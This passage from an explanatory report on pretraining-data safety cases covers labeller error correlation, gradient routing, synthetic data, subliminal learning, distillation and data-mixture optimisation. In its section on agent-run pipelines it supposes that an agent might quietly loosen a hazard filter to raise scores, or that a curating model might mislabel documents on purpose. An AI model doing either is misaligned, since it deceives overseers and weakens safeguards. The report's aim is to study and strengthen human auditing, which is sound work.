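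| Correlation between misses | Hazardous documents that both miss | Apparent recall of the first reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.2 (middle of the range for human forecasters) | 2.8% | 92% |
| 0.42 (leading models as judges) | 4.8% | 94% |
| 0.77 (models as forecasters) | 7.9% | 98% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 100% |

When two reviewers share blind spots, more hazardous documents get past both, and the filter looks better than it is. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, a filter that misses one hazardous document in ten would appear to miss about one in 40. Kim and colleagues found a similar distortion when they used one model's answers to mark another's. This method overrated models less accurate than the one used for marking, because wrong answers that matched that model's answers counted as correct.

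The correlation between reviewers' errors could be lower if the reviewers differ more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that leading models and open-weight models shared fewer errors with each other than with models in their own group. This suggests choosing a second reviewer that makes different errors from the first, as well as one that is accurate. If the first reviewer misses 10% of hazardous documents, the second misses 15%, and the correlation is only 0.2, together they miss about 3.6%. That is less than two reviewers would miss together if each missed 10% and the correlation were 0.42.

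### Are models better labellers than people?

Defenders of automated labelling can reply that people are poor at this work. Someone reading their five-hundredth virology abstract of the day will make mistakes, and few people can read technical papers in a dozen languages. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) notes that human labels reflect the confusions of whoever assigned them. A model applies the same instructions to every document without fatigue and can read far more of the corpus than any team could.

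Some of the apparent errors may not be errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* lists several possible reasons why automated judges differ from human raters in the same way. One is that the judges read the rules literally while the raters follow unwritten conventions. If so, a developer could sometimes improve the labels by writing a better definition.

The reply is a persuasive argument for letting models do most of the labelling, but a less persuasive one for leaving people out of the checking. By the arithmetic above, a person who misses more hazardous documents than the model does can still catch some that it missed, provided the two miss different ones. A virologist might recognise a dangerous procedure described in plain words, even if she had overlooked several obvious papers. And without some labels from people, a developer cannot tell whether models that agree with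 each other are accurate.

### What a person can check when an agent runs the pipeline

Developers could also have an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, design the filter. The agent could choose the data sources, write the filtering code, adjust the settings and repeat the process when the results are poor. Kyle O'Brien already has agents run his experiments around the clock.

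An agent could weaken a filter without anyone intending it. In the work of O'Brien and colleagues, models trained on weakly filtered data had better general scores than models trained on strongly filtered data, so an agent told to raise those scores would have a reason to loosen the filter. It would only need to change one number, such as the classifier's threshold, in a long series of edits. A model that curates data might also mislabel documents on purpose, which is another reason for people to keep a set of trusted labels that the model has not seen.

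People can still check several records that are much shorter than the corpus:

- The written definition of hazardous material and the prompts given to the labelling models, which a biosecurity specialist can criticise directly.
- The blocklist. At ten seconds a term, one person could read all 6,178 terms of the list described above in about 17 hours.
- The code and settings, with a dated history of changes and the name of whoever approved each one.
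- The number of documents removed from each source, since a sudden fall may mean that a filter has stopped working.
- The saved decision for each document, which a reviewer can compare with the result of running the filter again.

An agent's own summary of its work is less useful, because it is more model output that someone has to check against the code. The records can show that a certain classifier scored a document 0.003 and kept it, but a person must read the document to judge whether that was right. Auditors can do this for a sample.

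Auditors may be able to look for wrong labels without reading everything. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* describes a method that compares how each training example would change a classifier under its current label and under the closest alternative. The owner of the data calculates a few numbers for each example and sends only those to the auditor. This could suit hazardous text, which a developer may not want to hand over. But the method wasn't designed for this purpose, and it might miss a labeling mistake that is repeated in every similar document.

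### Confining a subject to part of the network

A developer who expects a labeller to miss some hazardous documents could instead choose a training method in which the missed documents do less harm. Gradient routing trains the model on the hazardous documents but is meant to store what it learns from them in a part of the network that the developer can later delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called selective gradient masking.

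The developer first reserves a small part of each layer for the forget domain. Training then depends on the label:

1. When a document has a hazardous label, only the reserved part changes.
2. When a document has a confident harmless label, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
3. When a document has no clear label, the whole network trains as usual.

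After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The method tolerates missed labels because the reserved weights specialise in the hazardous subject early in training. Training on a hazardous document that the labeller missed then mostly changes those weights.

Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in Spanish and English. They deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After the removal, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This share fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If the labelled Spanish had instead been filtered out before training, the model would have learned from all the unlabelled text.

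In a more realistic test, researchers used masking to keep biology out of a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general ability, the masked model was worse at predicting biology articles than models trained on filtered text. It needed about 5% more computing to reach the same general performance. Further training restored the lost biology after 350 steps in both the masked model and a model trained with a strict filter, but after only 50 steps in a model treated with unlearning.

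*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) used a related method to put virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language into separate modules. When every document had a correct label, removing a module worked about as well as filtering. When half the documents had no label, removing a module worked better. The filtered 800-million-parameter models predicted text on the withheld subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training, while the modular model did only as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60%.

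That is an improvement on filtering, but a model that has had 60% of the training on a dangerous subject could not support an inability argument. Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters and do not know whether their results would hold for the largest models. Shilov and colleagues call their experiments a proof of concept and expect that users could still put the missing knowledge in the prompt.

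In the Spanish experiment the missing labels were also random, whereas a real labeller tends to miss particular kinds of text. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* that routing also removed kinds of cheating that their monitor always missed, which is somewhat encouraging. But cheating on a task is a behaviour rather than a body of knowledge, and a protocol in plain language may have too little in common with the labelled papers for the reserved part of the model to absorb it.

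Routing would also change the argument from training data, because the developer could no longer claim that the model never learned the dangerous material, only that deleting part of the network removed it. The complete model would exist until the deletion, so the developer would have to secure or destroy it. But the developer could keep a version for trusted scientists, and the safety case would depend less on finding every hazardous document.

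## What changes when AI systems write the training data?

An AI system that labels documents can only keep or discard text that already exists. A system that writes documents adds new text, which may contain anything the system learned from its own corpus. Developers call text that a model wrote or rewrote synthetic data, and they use it partly because they are running short of human writing. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) measures the shortage with a ratio:

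α = *D* / *D\**

The paper cites a prediction that the next generation of models will need about 100 times more computing and 10 times more text. The web text available for pretraining would then be about 10% of the amount that makes the best use of the computing budget. Training on the same text again helps less and less after a few passes, so developers have models write more.

### How model-written text enters a corpus

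Many recent major models train partly on rephrased web pages, according to *It's All Training* (2026). A developer asks a model to rewrite a page, for example as questions and answers. Models also write textbook chapters, exercises and mathematical problems. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), one 7-billion-parameter model wrote both the rephrased pages and the textbooks, and the researchers trained about 600 small models on mixtures ranging from no synthetic text to only synthetic text. For programming, the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists synthetic code reviews, rewritten code and educational explanations in a corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens.

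In distillation, a smaller "pupil" model learns from a larger "teacher" model. The pupil can train on the teacher's answers to prompts or on the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token. These probabilities contain much more information than the text. In one version, the pupil writes the text and the teacher supplies only probabilities, so the corpus contains nothing the teacher wrote.

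Another kind of synthetic text is the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. *It's All Training* reports that laboratories have put reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 into other models' pretraining data, and points out that the laboratories control little beyond the initial question.

Web crawls collect text that people generated with chatbots and published without saying so. The record of the training data would list these pages as ordinary web pages. A developer could avoid most of them by using only pages collected before chatbots became common, but the model would then know nothing recent.

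*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent figures for the amount of synthetic text. The developers generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text. They trained their largest model on 17 trillion tokens from a 20-trillion-token mixture. If all the synthetic text went into the mixture and the model trained on no token twice, synthetic text made up roughly 30% to 50% of its training data. *It's All Training* introduces SYNTH, an entirely synthetic corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that models wrote from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a few thousand other pages.

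Rewriting can also multiply a filter's mistakes. SYNTH's developers expanded each passage 100 times. In the earlier example, a filter with 95% recall missed 2,000 hazardous documents. If a developer expanded each of them 100 times, the model would train on 200,000 hazardous texts. *It's All Training* cites evidence that models memorise rewritten text better than exact repetitions, so a fact that the filter missed in one document might then appear often enough for the model to learn it. A second round of filtering would catch some of the new texts, but a developer who filters only the original pages never checks the text that the model trains on.

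### From one inability argument to several

The developer has to show that the corpus did not teach the model the dangerous knowledge. If another model wrote part of the corpus, the developer also has to show either that the other model lacked the knowledge or that its output did not pass the knowledge on.

Showing that the teacher lacked the knowledge requires a second inability argument, with its own five premises about the teacher's corpus. That corpus may contain text from other models. For example, the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model trained on 8.2 trillion tokens. These include synthetic data from the developer's own models and from open-source ones, and a version of Nemotron-CC, a partly synthetic NVIDIA corpus. To show from the training data that A.X K2 lacks knowledge of a subject, its developer would need to know what several other companies' models had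 learned.

The earlier illustration gave five premises a 59% chance of all being true. If the same odds applied independently to a teacher, the chance that both models were ignorant would be about 35%. That figure underestimates the chance that the pupil is ignorant, because a teacher can know something and never pass it on. But developers usually choose strong teachers, which often know a great deal about dangerous subjects. Muse Spark, from which Meta distilled Muse Glimmer, is an example. In such cases the argument depends almost entirely on what the teacher passed on.

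Defenders of synthetic data can reply that it can make provenance easier to check. At ten seconds per title, a person could read SYNTH's list of Wikipedia articles in about four weeks. A model trained on SYNTH also declined to describe 67% of the subjects outside those articles, compared with 7% for a model trained on web text. But the developers designed a fifth of SYNTH's questions to call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, so the model's refusals reflect learned caution as well as ignorance. The list also doesn't cover facts that the models that wrote the data may have added from memory.

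### Traits that pass through unrelated data

If a teacher states a dangerous fact in its answers, a filter has a chance of catching it. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a teacher can also pass on traits through data that seem to have nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the experiment in four steps:

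1. The researchers give the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of numbers, and collect the answers.
3. They train a pupil on these questions and answers.
4. They ask the pupil about animals.

The researchers remove any answer that refers to the trait, so the pupil trains only on numbers. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) replicated this with a 7-billion-parameter model and a teacher that preferred cats. The original model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers, and a control pupil, trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, chose them in 2.9%. The pupil trained on numbers from the teacher that preferred cats chose them in 91.1%.

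Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and pupil started from the same model, and found none when a teacher based on GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model. A simplified calculation shows why a shared start matters. Let *d* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* be a matrix that describes how the outputs on some text respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about *Jd*. If a pupil with the original weights takes one training step to match the teacher's outputs, its weights change in proportion to *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

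*d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = ‖*Jd*‖²

If a pupil model starts with the same weights as its teacher, training it to match the teacher's output moves its weights towards the teacher's, whatever the text is about. A pupil trained only on the teacher's number sequences can therefore pick up the teacher's preference for cats. If the pupil starts with different weights, its weights are not guaranteed to move towards the teacher's.

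Later work found that a shared start helps a great deal but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo trained tens of thousands of pupils under different settings and counted how many favoured the teacher's animal more than every control pupil did. The table shows their results for teachers and pupils from Pythia, a family of small research models, and for pairs that mixed Pythia with another family, OLMo.

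| Teacher and pupil | Pupils that beat every control | Median gain among those pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

The percentages depend on the settings Tang and colleagues tried, but the effect shrinks considerably. Other researchers have found the effect fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it largely to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. But Tang and colleagues also produced the effect in a small model by training all the weights.

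Subliminal learning also works through ordinary prose, which matters when models train on rephrased web pages. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested a teacher model that favoured dolphins by having it paraphrase sentences hostile to them, such as one calling them vicious bullies. Models trained on these paraphrases chose dolphins 18.1 percentage points more often, nearly the same rise as from the teacher's paraphrases of unrelated sentences (19.1 points). A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the hostile sentences had no significant effect. Checking each paraphrase against its original would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

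### Do facts pass the same way?

Preferring a particular animal takes only a small change in a model that has already learned about animals, whereas a model that hasn't learned a laboratory protocol would have to acquire many new details. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that student models mostly picked up the subject of a teacher model's preference, such as cats, and were largely insensitive to whether the teacher loved or hated it. If students don't reliably pick up even the direction of a preference, subliminal learning seems an unlikely way for them to learn a protocol.

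In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a pupil model could gain a new ability from its teacher. They trained the teacher on 50,000 examples to predict the output of a small neural network with random weights, which no existing text could have taught it. The teacher then extended lists of words and answered general questions. The researchers removed digits and words related to the task from this text, then trained the pupil, a copy of the same original model, on what remained.

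The teacher's predictions had an *R*² of 0.92, meaning they explained 92% of the variation in the correct answers. A pupil trained on the teacher's probabilities reached 0.38, compared with 0.27 for a simple linear formula fitted to the original examples, so it had learned part of the rule. A pupil trained on the teacher's words scored 0.00, although it did learn to answer in the right format.

It was easier to strengthen an ability the pupil already had. A pupil trained only on the words of a teacher good at counting letters raised its score on that task from 27.3% to 59.8%. This could matter for filtered models that keep partial knowledge, although no one has tested it on hazardous subjects. The researchers found no transfer when the pupil came from a different model family.

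The closest evidence on memorised facts comes from Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*. They trained a copy of GPT-2, the teacher, to memorise 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with one of 1,000 labels. The labels were assigned at random, so no one could work out one from the others. They then trained pupil models on the teacher's probabilities for some of the sequences and tested them on the rest. A pupil that had seen 80% of the sequences gave the right label for 65% of those it had never seen, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

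A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose a teacher has 1,600 weights and its output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Each exact output gives the pupil one equation in those weights. After about 1,600 different equations, the pupil can solve for all the weights and reproduce every answer the teacher memorised. Large models are far more complicated, and GPT-2's pupils never recovered everything.

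These experiments show that probabilities can reveal facts that are missing from the training text, but they don't show that a pupil could learn virology from number sequences. The researchers trained and tested the GPT-2 pupils on the same kind of sequence. The effect also depended on how the researchers adjusted the probabilities, and in their smaller networks it weakened when they deleted the smallest probabilities, as developers often do to save space. No one has yet shown that one model can pass a fact about the world to another through text on a different subject.

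For a model that starts from random weights and trains on another company's text, the main danger is therefore that the text states the fact or gives enough hints for the model to infer it. The risk is greater when a developer trains one version of a model to match another version's output probabilities. Suppose a company keeps a filtered model for the public and trains a copy on the missing biology for trusted scientists. If it later used the scientists' version to train the public one, the two would share starting weights, and the scientists' version would have been trained on the biology that the filter was meant to withhold.

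### Distillation as a way to lose knowledge

Distillation can also leave a model's earlier knowledge in place. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained two student models, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights, to match the English-only model's probabilities. Both came to match it almost perfectly. But when the researchers trained both students on Korean for 500 steps, the one that started from the bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the English-only model.

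Two models can give nearly the same answers and still differ in how much hidden knowledge they keep. The fresh pupil had no hidden knowledge of Korean because it had learned only from the teacher's outputs, which contained very little Korean.

Developers rarely have a teacher model with no knowledge of the unwanted subject, so Lee and colleagues also tried teachers whose Korean they had suppressed by unlearning. Newly initialized students trained on these teachers' outputs relearned Korean much more slowly than the teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The method needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. A developer who already plans to distil a model could add the unlearning step with little extra work.

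The result still depends on how well the unlearning worked. In a similar experiment with arithmetic, one unlearning method suppressed multiplication and division less successfully than the others did and damaged the skills it was meant to preserve. Distillation also helped less with that method.

Lee and colleagues also tested a version that takes less compute on weapons-related knowledge, using the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They shrank every weight of the suppressed model by a quarter, then trained it to recover its earlier outputs, rather than training a new model from scratch. The model resisted relearning biology and cybersecurity better than it would have after unlearning alone, but its score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar balance between the two. No one knows whether a new model trained from scratch on a frontier model's outputs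 would stay ignorant of biology, or for how long. The language experiment also used 500 steps, a twentieth of the 10,000 that O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered models.

These findings are consistent with the leak of memorised labels. Behrens and Zdeborová did not suppress the labels their teacher model had memorised, and its probabilities leaked them. In Lee and colleagues' work, unlearning had already changed the probabilities the student models learned from. A developer who relies on distillation to remove knowledge therefore has to check the teacher's probabilities as well as its text.

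### Teaching false biology

Developers could also use synthetic text to teach a model false information in place of dangerous facts. Researchers at Anthropic reported some success with this. But when O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on false biology papers, the models' WMDP scores often rose, perhaps because the papers helped them guess. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the papers by rewriting real ones in two ways. The "weak" version made changes that non-experts were not meant to notice, while the "strong" version changed the papers radically and added many references to high-school cell biology.

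The filtered models seemed to learn the real material slightly more slowly during later training, but this was not a convincing improvement over filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that rewriting papers one at a time produced scattered errors rather than a consistent set of false beliefs.

The experiment shows a risk of judging synthetic text one document at a time. A biologist could correctly label each false paper as useless to a misuser, yet the papers together could still raise the model's score on the test developers use to detect dangerous knowledge.

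### What a lineage record would have to contain

Reading individual documents can still reveal a hazardous fact that a model has written out, but not a trait passed on through ordinary paraphrases or knowledge passed on through probabilities that no one stored as text. Checking a document's source is also less useful, because a model may have rewritten a harmless web page and added content of its own. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggest examining how training data would change a model's weights. They found that this change correlated with the teacher's hidden trait. An auditor could in principle look for a trait this way, but would need to know which one to look for.

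A record of provenance would therefore have to cover the models behind the text as well as the text itself. SYNTH's developers describe their process in enough detail to begin one:

| Entry | SYNTH | What an auditor would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Original material | 58,698 Wikipedia articles, 3,727 Wikibooks pages and 130 other documents | Whether any of it is hazardous |
| Models that wrote the text | A fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B for questions, a separate model for reasoning and answers, and Qwen3 8B for arithmetic | What these models knew and might have added |
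| Models that taught the writers | A frontier language model | What it knew and passed on |
| Expansion | 100 times for each passage | How often any hazardous passage recurs |

For models trained by distillation, the record should also state whether the student learned from the teacher's text or its output probabilities, and whether the two started from the same weights. It should say whether filters ran before or after the rewriting, and give the results of any tests of the teacher's dangerous knowledge. Each teacher would need the same kind of record.

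In practice, records of where the text came from soon run out. An auditor of SYNTH, for example, could trace its text to Gemma and Qwen but no further, because Google and Alibaba have not released the corpora used to train those models. The developer could still test the teacher models and assume that anything they can produce might be in the training data. For a strong commercial teacher, that could include most of the subject the filter was meant to remove.

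## What changes when an algorithm chooses the mixture of data?

After filtering a corpus and adding synthetic text, a developer still has to choose the data mixture, meaning the proportion of each kind of text to train on. Comparing mixtures by hand takes many training runs, so developers often let an algorithm choose. Hazardous documents are not spread evenly across the kinds of text, so a new mixture can change how many of them the model trains on even if the filter and the documents stay the same.

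### How an algorithm chooses

Suppose a corpus comes from *m* sources, such as news sites, scientific papers and code. A mixture gives each source *k* a weight *w*ₖ, which is the probability that the next piece of training text comes from that source. These weights add up to 1 and are separate from the weights inside the model. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes the task as finding the mixture *w* that minimises

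*L*(*θ*(*w*))

where *θ*(*w*) is the model that results from training on *w*, and *L* is its loss on text or questions kept out of training. A developer can also maximise a test score. An exact answer would require training a full-sized model on every candidate mixture, so practical methods rely on cheaper estimates.

DoReMi, which Xie and colleagues published in 2023, uses two small models. The first serves as a reference. While the second trains, the algorithm compares the two models' losses on each source and raises the weight of the sources where the second is furthest behind. It is looking for

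min over *θ*, max over *w*, of Σ *w*ₖ (*ℓ*ₖ(*θ*) − *ℓ*ₖ(reference))

where *ℓ*ₖ is a model's average loss on source *k*. The developer then averages the weights over the whole run and uses them to train a larger model. According to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), the weights can swing so much during the run that a stable answer may take a large fraction of the corpus. *DomainPilot* (2026) adds that DoReMi triples the total computing and that its developers showed it working only on 30 billion tokens, far fewer than commercial developers use.

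RegMix trains many small models on different random mixtures, fits a formula that predicts a model's result from its mixture, and then searches for the mixture with the best prediction. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained 512 models of 50 million parameters this way, which took about 360 H100 hours, or roughly $1,440 at $4 an hour. On 50 mixtures held out of the fitting, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of about 0.9. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) found that slightly more than three runs per source were enough, using models of only 30 million parameters.

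Other methods choose individual documents by estimating each one's influence, meaning how much it would improve the target score. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic suggest using influence instead to find and remove the documents that most raise a model's score on tests of harmful abilities. But if the target is a score on ordinary biology questions, influence estimates could favour documents that also teach something hazardous.

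AI agents can now search for selection methods too. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs that picked about 14 million documents from a pool of 553 million, using features such as length, repetitiveness and topic. The system trained small models on a sample of each selection and reported the results to the agent, which wrote another program. Agents based on three language models wrote 1,200 programs. Models trained on the best programs' selections predicted text better than models trained on data chosen by four other methods, but the advantage over random selection disappeared in the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters. The gains on general tests were not statistically significant.

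Agents also select data for later stages of training. In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026), each agent chose its own sources and ways of processing them. Among other things, one agent turned a small model's wrong answers to science questions into correct, reasoned ones. *Data Mixing Agent* (2025) describes a model trained to predict the next mixture weights from a training run's history, so the mixture can change during the run.

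### The target determines which sources grow

None of these methods accounts for hazard unless the developer adds a measure of it. The clearest evidence of what happens without one comes from Wettig and colleagues, who sorted a web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and, separately, into 24 formats such as news articles and tutorials. They used RegMix to find the best mixture for two tests: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. The table shows the percentage of the mixture that went to three categories likely to contain biology and medicine.

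| Mixture | Science and technology | Health | Academic writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 4.1% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Best predicted for HellaSwag | 2.3% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| Best predicted for MMLU | 26.3% | 14.0% | 16.8% |
| Best predicted for both tests | 25.5% | 7.1% | 16.9% |
| FineWeb-Edu quality filter | 15.8% | 14.3% | 9.7% |
| DCLM-fasttext quality filter | 8.4% | 7.6% | 4.9% |

When the algorithm optimised the mixture for MMLU, it multiplied the share of science and technology by 6.4. It might have gone further, but the researchers had capped every category at 6.5 times its original share to avoid running out of documents. When it optimised for HellaSwag, it cut the same category nearly in half. Optimising the mixture can therefore raise or lower a model's exposure to hazardous text, but developers of leading models usually want high scores on difficult science questions.

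The effect can be larger for scientific papers, because both their topic and their format are favoured. Wettig and colleagues multiplied the topic and format weights to set the share of each combination. For MMLU, academic writing about science and technology would get 26.3% × 16.8%, or about 4.4% of the mixture. If topic and format were unrelated, it would make up only about 0.1% of the original corpus. Its true share is probably higher because scientists do much of the academic writing, but the mixture could still require more documents than were available. When that happened, the researchers used every document in the combination.

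The two quality filters in the table raise the share of science without setting any weights. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, and keeping only the highest-scoring pages nearly quadrupled the share of science and technology. A developer could therefore list a "quality" filter in the corpus's provenance without noticing that the filter also changed the mixture.

Developers have used optimised mixtures in released models. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a web mixture that greatly increased the weight of science, mathematics, technology and software development. Academic documents made up about 10% of the available text and 14% of the full pretraining mixture, while code went from 1.5% to 7%. For cyberattacks, the extra code may be the main concern.

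### What is measured and what is inferred

The shares in the table are measured, but the increase in hazardous documents along with them is inferred. Wettig and colleagues' science category includes mathematics and technology as well as biology, so the algorithm might have added mostly harmless pages. Wettig and colleagues tested their models on general knowledge and common sense, Meng and colleagues also used general tests, and neither group measured hazardous knowledge.

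Some indirect evidence for the inference comes from Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that an overly aggressive version of their filter for weapons-related text mainly lowered scores on ordinary chemistry and biology questions. This suggests that some of the flagged text also helps with ordinary science, so an algorithm aiming for science scores would have a reason to include it. However, the threshold they chose caused no significant drop on those questions, so the overlap may be small or consist mostly of harmless documents.

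The blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues built also flagged a slightly larger share of documents in the later, more scientific stage of training, but it flags plenty of ordinary biology. A better test would train two models on the same filtered corpus, one with the data sources in their original proportions and one with proportions optimised for science questions, and compare what the models know about hazardous subjects. Both models would need to be large enough to learn such facts.

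### How the mixture changes exposure

If *h*ₖ is the share of documents in source *k* that are hazardous after filtering, and the model reads *N* documents, the expected number of hazardous documents it reads is

*E* = *N* Σ *w*ₖ*h*ₖ

Suppose 100 documents per million are hazardous in life science and 1 per million elsewhere, and the model reads 100 million documents. If life science is 5% of the mixture, the model reads 5 million life science documents, of which 500 are hazardous. The other 95 million include 95 more, for a total of 595. If an algorithm raises life science to 20%, the total becomes 2,000 + 80, or 2,080. That is 3.5 times as many hazardous documents, although the filter has made the same decisions about every document.

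To bring the total back to 595, the developer would have to cut the rate in life science from 100 per million to about 26. If the filter caught 95% of the dangerous material in that source before, it would now need to catch about 98.7%. The rates in this example are invented, and real ones may differ much less between sources. If life science had only twice the rate of other sources, the same change in the mixture would raise exposure by about 14%.

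A safety case that reports only a filter's average recall, or the share of hazardous documents in the whole corpus, would not reveal this change. If the developer approved the filter when life science was 5% of the mixture, that approval relied on an estimate of exposure that is no longer accurate. It doesn't automatically extend to the new mixture, even if the filter is unchanged.

This could happen often because mixtures change throughout development. In a realistic simulation of development, Chen, Murray and colleagues added code, added scientific and mathematical documents, revised one source, removed another and then split the revised source by topic, recalculating the mixture after each change. Olmo 3's developers also optimised their mixture of web topics on an older corpus and applied the result to a new one, expecting the same preferences to hold. This is a reasonable assumption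 about general performance, but the new corpus might have a different share of hazardous documents in each topic.

### Reading the same document several times

The formula counts every time a model trains on a hazardous document, including repeats. Suppose the corpus has 5 million life-science documents, 500 of them hazardous, and the mixture calls for 20 million. The model trains on each document four times on average, so the formula counts the 500 hazardous documents as 2,000. The developer's list of documents would be the same under both mixtures.

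Olmo 3's developers removed duplicates, which cut the number of web documents by about three-quarters, and then deliberately repeated the pages with the highest quality scores. In one example from their report, they discarded the bottom 40% of pages and used the top 5% seven times each. If a hazard filter missed a clear technical explanation, that explanation could receive a high quality score and so appear in the training data more often than a confused one.

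Repetition doesn't make it more likely that a document about a dangerous fact gets past the filter, but it gives the model more chances to learn the fact if one does. In the earlier example, the fact appears in 10 documents, and a filter with 95% recall leaves half a document on average. If the model reads each remaining document seven times, it reads about 3.5 copies on average. Olmo 3's developers cite evidence that repeating text more than a handful of times brings rapidly diminishing returns, but that evidence is about general training, and a few readings may matter more for a rare fact. Seven readings of one document are also probably worth less than seven documents that explain the fact in different ways.

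### Filtering before optimising

If a developer filters the corpus before choosing the mixture, the algorithm cannot select the removed documents or base its weights on their benefits. This order is better than optimising first, but the algorithm can still give more weight to the documents that remain.

Suppose the filter removes 40% of the life-science documents, including 95% of the hazardous ones. If the algorithm then restores life science to its old share of the data, it draws each remaining document about 1.67 times as often. The model then trains on about 8.3% as much hazardous text as it would have without the filter, rather than the 5% expected from the filter's recall alone.

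O'Brien and colleagues made a similar adjustment in their later stage of training. To keep the amount of scientific text about the same, their weak filter replaced the documents it removed with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved. However, this could also make any hazardous documents that the classifier had wrongly approved appear more often.

### Capping sensitive sources

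A developer can also set an upper limit on the weight of each sensitive source. In the life-science example, keeping the expected number of hazardous documents below 1,000 would require

9,900*w* + 100 ≤ 1,000

so life science could make up at most about 9% of the mixture. The developer would need a reliable estimate of the hazardous share in each source to set such a limit.

Optimisers can already handle limits of this kind. To prevent excessive repetition, Chen, Murray and colleagues required *w*ₖ ≤ *cN*ₖ/*R*, where *N*ₖ is the number of tokens in source *k*, *R* is the number of tokens training needs, and *c* is the most times training may use the source. They set *c* to 4 and compared several ways of enforcing the limit. Applying it only to the small trial models failed because the algorithm then proposed a mixture that used one source five times. Applying it to the final choice of weights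 worked and gave the best results. When the researchers relaxed the limit, the weights of useful sources such as software development rose steadily, which shows that the limit had been keeping them lower.

Some selection methods limit the change indirectly. One of the best programs in *AutoData* picks half its documents at random and selects the other half from a random pool with twice as many documents as it needs. Even if it favoured life science as strongly as possible, that subject's share would be at most 1.5 times what random selection would give. The agent included the random half to preserve variety, and a later version of the program could drop it.

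A cap on one source may also let hazardous text in through others. Wettig and colleagues' topic classifier agreed with a much larger model on 93.5% of the pages that the larger model was confident about, but on only 87% in its worst category. A cap on science doesn't affect a virology paper labelled "education". The algorithm might also compensate for the cap by adding health pages or academic writing. In the experiments of Chen, Murray and colleagues, tighter limits shifted weight towards less useful subjects such as literature, which would be harmless. Whether a developer could rely on such a shift would depend on the sources and the target.

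### Adding a penalty for hazard

Instead of a fixed cap, the developer could add a cost for hazardous material to the quantity the algorithm minimises:

*L*(*θ*(*w*)) + *μ* Σ *w*ₖ*ĥ*ₖ

Here *ĥ*ₖ is an estimate of the hazardous share in source *k*, and *μ* sets how much performance the developer is willing to give up to reduce it. Chen, Murray and colleagues used a different penalty, which discouraged mixtures far from the corpus's original proportions. This penalty worsened the mixture's predicted performance but improved the trained model's actual performance, because the predictions were imperfect. A moderate hazard penalty might therefore reduce performance less than the prediction formula suggests, although their experiment did not test one.

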